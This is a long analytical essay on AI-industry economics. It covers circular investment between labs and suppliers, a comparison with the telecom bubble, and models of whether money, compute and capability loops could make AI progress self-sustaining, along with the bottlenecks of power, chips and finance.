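Some of these deals are much more circular than others. Amazon may invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. Amazon's new money could cover at most a quarter of that spending. In November, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together provided 22% of what Anthropic raised. The suppliers' shares have no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they give the suppliers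 little formal control. Google is a large supplier as well as an investor, and Anthropic's commitment to spend on Google's cloud has reached about $121 billion.

### Gains that exist on paper

Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion in an April 2026 filing, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. If the stake had risen in line with the company's value, less dilution from later share sales, it would have been worth somewhere under $300 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading.

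Amazon's stake in Anthropic can't pay for a data centre until Amazon sells the shares or borrows against them. Amazon's free cash flow shrank almost to nothing while the stake was growing. Amazon can report a rise in the stake's value as profit, but it would also have to report a loss if that value fell.

Anthropic, by contrast, reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and under accounting rules it had to record that increase as a loss. Amazon, which held $42 billion of these notes, recorded a gain from the same rise in value, though neither company paid or received any cash.

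### The telecom precedent

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent money to new network companies to buy equipment. Lucent, one of the largest makers, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans by 2000, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. Then the customers ran short of money. Winstar, to which Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion, went bankrupt in 2001. Lucent lost both the loans and the orders, and its shares fell from over $80 in 1999 to under $1 in 2002. Much of the optical fibre laid in those years went unused for a long time.

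People who see a bubble in AI argue that suppliers are again propping up their own sales. Dubach estimates in *AI Capex Arms Race* that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capital expenditure. Dubach also cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year. Cahn took $150 billion of yearly Nvidia sales, doubled it to include the cost of the rest of the data centre, and doubled it again so the companies using the compute could earn a 50% margin.

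The 15% figure overstates the problem because it compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that lasts several years. On Epoch's assumptions, an owner must earn back roughly a fifth of a data centre's cost each year. The hyperscalers would then need about $160 billion a year to recover their $777 billion of spending for 2026. Adding their spending for 2025 and 2027 brings the total to about $470 billion a year, or 3.6 times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Some of the buildings serve customers who don't use AI, and revenue from better advertising or search can pay for others. But the laboratories can't spend all their revenue on compute, so AI revenue still has to grow several times over within about two years to justify the investment.

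Defenders reply that the chips are in use, whereas much of the fibre was not. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points to high utilisation of existing data centres and estimates that new ones pay for themselves quickly, but also warns that demand is uncertain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending did not buy enough compute to meet demand. Owners were renting out three-year-old H100s at their original prices, whereas a glut would have pushed those prices down.

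Suppliers also differ in how much they risk. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is about 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 ($216 billion), a smaller proportion than Lucent's. The investment is in shares, so OpenAI can't default on it. Broadcom's guarantee is much closer to what Lucent did. Its reported limit of $29 billion is about 45% of Broadcom's 2025 revenue, though sales have grown fast since then and the racks would cover some of the loss.

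The speed at which chips lose value weakens the defenders' case. Most of that value is gone within several years, so investors who build too early can't simply wait for demand to catch up. Fibre laid in 2000, by contrast, was still useful a decade later, when new companies bought the capacity cheaply.

Rental prices alone won't settle the dispute, because they also fall when supply catches up with healthy demand. The number of chip-hours providers sell would be more informative. If rents fall while nearly every chip is busy and developers' revenue keeps rising, supply is catching up with healthy demand. If rents fall and chips stand idle, as some unsold Nvidia servers did in late 2026, builders have probably overestimated demand. It also matters whether laboratories pay for compute from sales or with their suppliers' money. Anthropic pays for its current compute from sales, but OpenAI does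 not yet. The clearest sign of trouble would be lenders calling on Broadcom or Google to honour their guarantees.

### Is money or hardware scarcer?

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck* is a sponsored article in The Information, based on a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It puts the cost of meeting demand for data centres by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. These companies constantly need to raise money, so they have an interest in presenting capital as the bottleneck. Two of the executives also made points that weaken the argument. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said capital markets would always finance contracts with customers who have strong credit, and Lambda's Charles Fisher described the difficulty as partly one of timing, since data centres take years to build.

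Epoch's case study leads to the opposite conclusion, that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term. Anthropic's accounts support this. It had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Yet it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter because it couldn't get enough chips on good terms at short notice. If the price difference was similar to the one between CoreWeave's short contracts and typical five-year deals, Anthropic paid about $3 billion extra that quarter.

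Anthropic's compute disadvantage was partly a result of its earlier caution. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that some competitors were "YOLO-ing" by taking on too much risk. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and that OpenAI's Sam Altman was right to buy early. That argument looks less convincing than it did when chips were scarce, because OpenAI's revenue has not grown for two months and its compute commitments average nearly four times its run rate.

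Whether money or compute is scarcer therefore depends on the buyer. Anthropic can raise more money than it can quickly turn into compute. OpenAI may soon find money the scarcer of the two if its sales don't recover. Money has always been scarcer for a start-up with no track record and no guarantor, although a strong partner can help. Meta, for example, has promised to buy any capacity built for its deal with Nebius that Nebius can't sell to others, which lets Nebius borrow against Meta's credit.

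Cheap credit also depends partly on the shortage of chips. Lenders accept racks as security because they expect to rent them out or sell them if the borrower fails. If chips became plentiful, the racks would be worth less and guarantees would become riskier for the suppliers who give them. A developer could then be unable to borrow the money to buy chips, even though they were cheap.

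## Do money, compute and capability form a loop that speeds itself up?

A laboratory that earns more from a better model can buy more chips and train an even better one. It can also use the model to look for better algorithms. Both are feedback loops, because some of the output becomes an input. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have such loops. For example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on old ones.

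Hardly anybody disputes that such loops exist in AI. A stronger claim is that they make AI improve faster than it otherwise would. A much stronger claim is that progress would keep speeding up even without more researchers, chips or money from outside. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good made this strongest claim in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines that do all the research could still make slower and slower progress.

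### The strength of a loop

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose new researchers and chips alone would make algorithms 10% more efficient each year. In a loop with a strength of 0.5, that improvement makes models better at research, which adds another 5% a year. The extra 5% adds 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20% a year. The loop doubles the rate of progress, but progress slows if the laboratory stops adding people and chips. A loop with strength *s* below one multiplies the growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − *s*).

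The table shows what happens if outside inputs stop growing when algorithmic efficiency is doubling every year. It assumes that the strength never changes and that the same research effort always adds the same absolute amount of efficiency.

| Strength | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
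| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

At a strength of 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Real progress would reach some limit first, but could be extremely fast until then.

### The research loop

In the research loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms sooner. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves, *C* capability, and *R* research effort, a single measure that combines people, AI researchers and experiments. The elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$. When *A* rises by 1%, $\dot A$ changes by this percentage:

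$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The product after it is the effect of the loop. If the total exceeds one, $\dot A$ grows by a larger percentage than *A*, so the growth rate $\dot A/A$ rises and progress accelerates. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing gives the condition for the strength of the loop:

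$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Cunningham and colleagues call the fraction the return to research. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They treat better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, and assume that algorithms raise capability by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per unit of log compute.

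That leaves the effect of capability on research effort, which must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154. Cunningham's team describe this as a 15% gain in research productivity for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Strictly, 0.154 is a change in the natural logarithm, which corresponds to an increase of 17%. Each additional point takes 17% more training compute or, if the gain comes from algorithms alone, algorithms that are 17% more efficient. With a return to research of one, that improvement in algorithms takes 17% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if the previous point raised research effort by 17%.

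The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

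### How fragile the estimate is

The survey is the weakest input. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure also comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the strength between 0.14 and 0.28.

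Even a true fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would raise research productivity less than fourfold, because experiments also need chips. If staff account for a third of research costs, the gain raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, and the strength falls to 0.19.

The 9% figure may also be too low for today's models. It is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added much more than the earlier ones. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the next four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four would have added 17 log percentage points, which is above the threshold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report one sign of such a change. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with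 only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

The return to research matters just as much, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In the table, research effort still grows threefold a year and the gain per point stays at 0.087.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
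| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop would already be self-sustaining at the tenfold rate, which is Anson Ho's rough guess for the whole training process. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, now that laboratories use far more compute to run AI researchers, and that would make the return lower.

The slope of 6.5 is more secure, though it may include some effect from newer methods. A slope of 5.2 would raise the threshold to 19%. The index's arbitrary scale makes no difference here, because rescaling it to double the slope would also halve the gain per point.

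Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't need surveys. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by *γ*, which measures the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Older estimates put *γ* at 0.15 to 0.3, which makes one ECI point worth about 16% to 35% more copies. For the product to reach 0.154 with the higher value, a laboratory would have to spend 51% of its research budget on running AI researchers. With the lower value, even its whole budget would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes this share.

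### The loop through money

In the economic loop, capability brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces capability. If a laboratory spends a fixed share of its revenue on training compute and chip prices stay constant, 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute, an elasticity of one. The strength of the loop is then the log growth in revenue per ECI point multiplied by 6.5.

Nobody has measured how much revenue an extra point causes, so the following sum is only an illustration. According to You and Bye, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. The best ECI scores were rising by about 14 points a year:

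$$\frac{\ln 4.7}{14}\times 6.5 = 0.72$$

| Period | Revenue growth, yearly rate | Log growth per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.7-fold | 0.111 | 0.72 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.5-fold | 0.144 | 0.94 |
| August to October 2026 | 2.4-fold | 0.063 | 0.41 |

The result is below one even in the best period and probably overstates the effect of capability. If half of the log growth in 2025 came from diffusion rather than from better models, the strength would be 0.36.

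Labs also don't turn every extra dollar of revenue into training compute. They need chips to serve the new customers, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP even though its revenue had grown enormously.

A company with an impressive model can raise more money for compute from investors than the model earns in sales, which makes the loop stronger than it appears in the table. But investors' money comes from outside the loop, so if progress depends on a growing supply of it, the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

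### When everybody wants more chips

The calculation also assumes that a laboratory can buy more compute without raising the price. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of an H100-hour on a one-year contract rose by 38%. Suppose prices rise by that much whenever AI companies double their spending. Twice the money then buys only 1.45 times as many chip-hours, and the elasticity of compute to money falls from 1 to ln 1.45 ÷ ln 2 = 0.54. The strength for 2025 drops from 0.72 to just under 0.4. If suppliers could not add any chips, it would drop to zero, and the extra money would go to the chips' owners and manufacturers. They could invest it in new factories and data centres, but those take years to build.

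A single company can escape this limit by taking compute from its rivals. For example, if two laboratories each spend $10 billion on a fixed supply of 10 billion chip-hours, the price is $2 per chip-hour and each gets 5 billion.

| Spending | Price per chip-hour | Laboratory A gets | Laboratory B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend $10 billion | $2 | 5 billion hours | 5 billion hours |
| Only A doubles its spending | $3 | 6.7 billion hours | 3.3 billion hours |
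| Both double their spending | $4 | 5 billion hours | 5 billion hours |

When only laboratory A doubles its spending, its own accounts show a working loop because more revenue buys more compute, but the two laboratories together gain nothing. Anthropic did something similar when it rented Colossus 1 from a competitor.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, output can represent either one firm's revenue or the whole economy's. They say the economic loop is clearly already operating for a single firm. It is much weaker for the whole economy, because AI's measured contribution to output is still small and the world as a whole has no outside supplier to rent chips from.

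### How the loops add up

Both loops run through capability, so their effects add. One ECI point gained today brings back 0.56 of a point through better algorithms and, on the 2025 figures, 0.72 through larger training runs. There is also a mixed route, in which revenue buys compute for research and the research improves algorithms. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and the return to research is one, this route adds two-thirds of 0.72, or 0.48. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

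$$\text{research loop}+\text{economic loop}+\text{mixed route}>1$$

and the total here is 1.76.

That total is hard to believe. With a strength so far above one, the best scores should have risen faster each year, particularly as investors were adding outside money, but they rose fairly steadily. If diffusion accounts for half of the revenue growth and rising chip prices have the effect calculated above, the economic loop shrinks to 0.19 and the mixed route to 0.13, which brings the total to 0.88. With the higher METR survey figure for the research loop, the total is 0.60. These corrections are guesses, and reasonable guesses can put the total above or below one.

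*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this result to networks in which progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In Cunningham's version, each entry in a table of elasticities is the percentage by which additions to one resource rise when another resource increases by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network, exceeds one.

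Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency speeds up its own improvement by 0.5% and purchases of compute by 0.6%, while 1% more compute speeds up purchases of compute by 0.5% and improvement in efficiency by 0.6%. Neither resource can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.5% is less than 1%. But when both rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 0.5% + 0.6% = 1.1%. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is therefore 1.1, and because it exceeds 1, the two resources accelerate together.

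In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Growth can't literally be infinite, but the simulation suggests that a little automation elsewhere could matter a great deal once AI does all the software research.

Their work has several forerunners. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) derived conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) was an early formal model of how quickly AI might take off. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates the economic loop, in which investment in compute leads to more automation, higher output and more investment.

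Economists tend to be more confident about loops that include physical production. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, but automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops that look most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they require building factories.

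Data can form another loop, since companies produce useful training data as a by-product of their work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that this makes growth explode in their model if companies can keep adding capital. If capital is fixed, automation becomes very slow in the long run, and people still do some tasks for a long time, though their share shrinks.

### If AI did all the research

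The figure of 0.56 applies to laboratories where people still do much of the work. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about what would happen after AI took over all of it. In the simplest model of full automation, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The two elasticities that link algorithms to research effort then multiply to one, so the strength of the loop equals the return to research.

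Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, report central estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. On the average figures, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress after about a year and a half would be ten times as fast as it is today.

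The uncertainty range extends well below one for two of the three fields. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed that compute, in which case the return would be lower with a fixed number of chips. Chan's team conclude that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

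*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress that the simple model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on those tasks. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI still can't do hold up the rest. The return on both therefore has to exceed one:

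| Kind of progress | Central estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Progress accelerated without outside inputs in 49% of the simulations. That share rose from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest algorithmic progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The result therefore depends largely on the rate of algorithmic progress, as it does in Cunningham's calibration.

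Forecasters have become much more confident that the loop will speed itself up. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

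The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, went further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This supports the claim that the loop raises growth, but it is weaker evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, because a loop with a strength of 0.5 would also produce a large speed-up. To support the stronger claim, they would need to show that each new model adds more to research than the next improvement requires.

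### How the loop could fade

The loop may weaken as AI uses up the easy improvements. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and agents with newer models or better instructions might well get further.

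AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost $500,000 each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total from $1 million to $550,000. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another $45,000. A laboratory would progress rapidly at first, then slow down until somebody improved the other part.

The acceleration might also be limited to narrow capabilities, because a computer can often check whether an algorithm has become more efficient but can't check most of the work that customers pay for. In that case the research loop would do little to speed up the economic loop.

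Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the mathematics behind many of these forecasts. The usual equations treat feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If it is always at least three months, there are at most four cycles a year. Each cycle can bring a larger gain than the last, but capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, however strong the feedback is, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

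Progress could still speed up indefinitely. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would suggest under standard models that the measure would become infinite at a particular date. Ord shows that if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would remain finite at every date.

Ord also warns against relying on a single measurement of the loop's strength. A value above one today is some evidence for an explosion and a value below one is some evidence against it, but the strength can change as AI improves. Researchers would need to know how quickly it is changing and how far laboratories can shorten the generation time. Society could face many of the same dangers even without self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace stayed constant after that, each year would bring as much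 progress as human researchers alone would make in a decade.

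## Which step limits how fast the loop can turn?

A loop's speed depends on its strength, meaning how much each turn brings back, and on how long a turn takes. In each turn, a laboratory sells a new capability, raises money, signs contracts for compute, waits for the compute to arrive and trains the next model. Most of these steps take months, but waiting for compute can take years.

Anthropic's commercial steps were quick. Its revenue jumped within months of Claude Opus 4.5's release, and Epoch AI finds that lenders arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's November 2025 building plan in early 2026. Lenders are paying out the money more slowly. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after Anthropic announced the plan.

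As a rough allowance, suppose sales take three months, contracts another three and training four. A turn then takes:

- about 10 months if the laboratory can rent chips that already exist
- about 34 months if somebody has to spend two years building a data centre
- about 64 months if somebody has to spend four and a half years building a chip factory.

If every turn multiplies compute by four and each has to finish before the next begins, the delay makes an enormous difference:

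| Time per turn | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 3 years | 1.59-fold | 16-fold |
| 5 years | 1.32-fold | 5.3-fold |

Companies can get around this limit by ordering before the last turn has paid off, but then they have to predict their needs further ahead. To keep growing fourfold a year, a laboratory must order enough to reach four times its present capacity if orders take one year to arrive, and 64 times if they take three. Axios reports that a laboratory risks losing its margin if it buys too much and losing customers if it buys too little. Anthropic nonetheless signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, about ten times what it had at the end of 2025, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*.

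### Do larger projects take longer?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of laboratories' compute would soon slow. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide about the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the last, because it requires things nobody has in stock.

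| What the laboratory needs | Compute investment at which it needs it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
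| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay that until about 2035.

Some companies have built much faster. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, less than the 150 days Epoch AI normally allows just to fit out a building once its roof is on. The large American sites in Epoch AI's database take from 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, and the fastest, Colossus 2, is also one of the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but its *Largest AI Data Center*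 forecast in June 2026 that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

A laboratory can also spread its compute over many sites. Developers are building five data centres at once for Anthropic, each a medium-sized project of 168 to 430 megawatts. Epoch's argument is therefore weaker for buildings than for chip factories, since the same few factories supply all the sites.

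The slowdown had not begun by 2026, when OpenAI's spending on compute was still tripling each year. But OpenAI can grow that fast partly because it is taking a larger share of the world's chips, and its share can't keep rising indefinitely.

### How much headroom do the laboratories have?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A later Epoch AI estimate puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic at 1.19 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation. Adding the laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38%. The rest is used by smaller developers and cloud customers, and for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. These shares are uncertain. If new chips take six months rather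 than three to enter operation, only about 12 million were running, and the two companies' share was 24%.

Suppose the two companies begin with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so after *t* years it is 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

| Year | Share of all AI compute | Share of the compute added that year |
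|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new compute, so from then on they could grow only as fast as the industry does. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did most recently, they would reach 100% in less than four years.

The real figures are slightly ahead of this example. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are getting about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026. By the end of 2027 he expects them to take half of new capacity, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects this because they can outbid everyone else. A megawatt costs about $10–15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from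 one.

Patel made that forecast in August, before OpenAI's revenue stalled and Anthropic began to return chips to SpaceX. Google and Meta also own their chips and don't have to sell rivals access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore stop gaining share long before they reach 84%.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans already imply slower growth. Parekh puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and just over 15 in 2028, so its yearly growth falls from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold and then to about 1.6-fold. OpenAI wants 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, or 74% growth a year. If OpenAI's computing power per watt keeps rising by about a third a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, its compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year. Both companies may still sign more contracts, but neither has yet planned for fourfold growth a year through the decade.

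### What fourfold growth would take after that

Once the laboratories stop gaining share of the world's compute, their own compute can quadruple only if the world's does. Spending is already very large, with nine leading cloud companies on course for capital expenditure of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Epoch notes that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output.

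AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To buy four times as much compute as the year before, the industry must therefore spend about 3.1 times as much (4 ÷ 1.3). The table starts from spending of 1% of world output and holds output constant. It also includes a case in which spending only doubles, which would buy 2.6 times as much compute.

| Years later | Spending doubles each year | Spending grows 3.1-fold each year |
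|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of output | 3% of output |
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 29% |
| 4 | 16% | 90% |
| 5 | 32% | More than all output |

The world saves roughly a quarter of its output, and those savings also have to pay for houses, roads and all other investment. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, AI spending would use up all those savings in about three years. To keep AI spending below 10% of output until then, output would have to grow by about 43% a year, compared with about 3% today. After that, output would have to triple every year to keep AI's share from rising further. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

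Lenders and governments would come under financial strain well before the savings ran out. Patel's interview discusses whether AI investment of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries.

Electricity sets a similar limit. At OpenAI's rate of improvement in compute per watt, quadrupling compute every year requires tripling power every year. Patel expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If additions instead tripled every year from 30 gigawatts in 2026, they would total about 3,600 gigawatts through 2030, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations today. Patel expects new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, which would postpone this limit but not remove it.

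### The tightest limit over the next year

Money can do little to increase the number of working chips within a year, because manufacturers and builders have already made most of the decisions. Microsoft, for example, invested about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Microsoft had the cash to invest the full amount. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion for the same reason.

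Chips depend on scarce memory and packaging, which Epoch AI identifies as the bottlenecks in 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory will rise from 47% of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while their total capital expenditure grows by 50%. Their spending on memory would more than double, but TrendForce expects the supply of memory for servers and AI chips to grow by only 27%, so most of the extra money would go into higher prices.

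Those shares look too high. Alphabet told investors that all servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, so memory alone can hardly reach 68% unless its price rises much more. But even a smaller increase would mean capital expenditure overstates the growth in compute.

Customer adoption is the other step that could limit the loop in the short term. In the spring of 2026, customers wanted more than Anthropic could serve, so the pace of adoption was not limiting the company. By the autumn, OpenAI's revenue was flat and some servers were unsold, so OpenAI may have been short of customers rather than chips.

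### Two to five years ahead

Many people in the data-centre business see power as the main limit over this period. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled the costs, taxes, revenues and timetables behind companies' decisions on where to build, and concluded that "time to power is what matters most". *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that in most American markets, builders can put up the shell of a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but the average wait for power is four years.

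Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that American developers plan for their own data centres, more than Patel expects the AI industry to add worldwide from 2026 to 2028. Many of these plants may never open, but developers have a strong reason to try because waiting four years for power costs far more than paying extra for it. Electricity makes up only about 7% of the yearly cost of a large site, so doubling its price raises the cost of compute by about 7%. By contrast, Parekh estimates that it would be worth $1.3 billion to Anthropic to get its capacity a month early.

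Finance is likely to become a tighter limit than power. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, and 王 reports that S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Alphabet's shares then fell by more than 12%, although disappointing advertising revenue also contributed.

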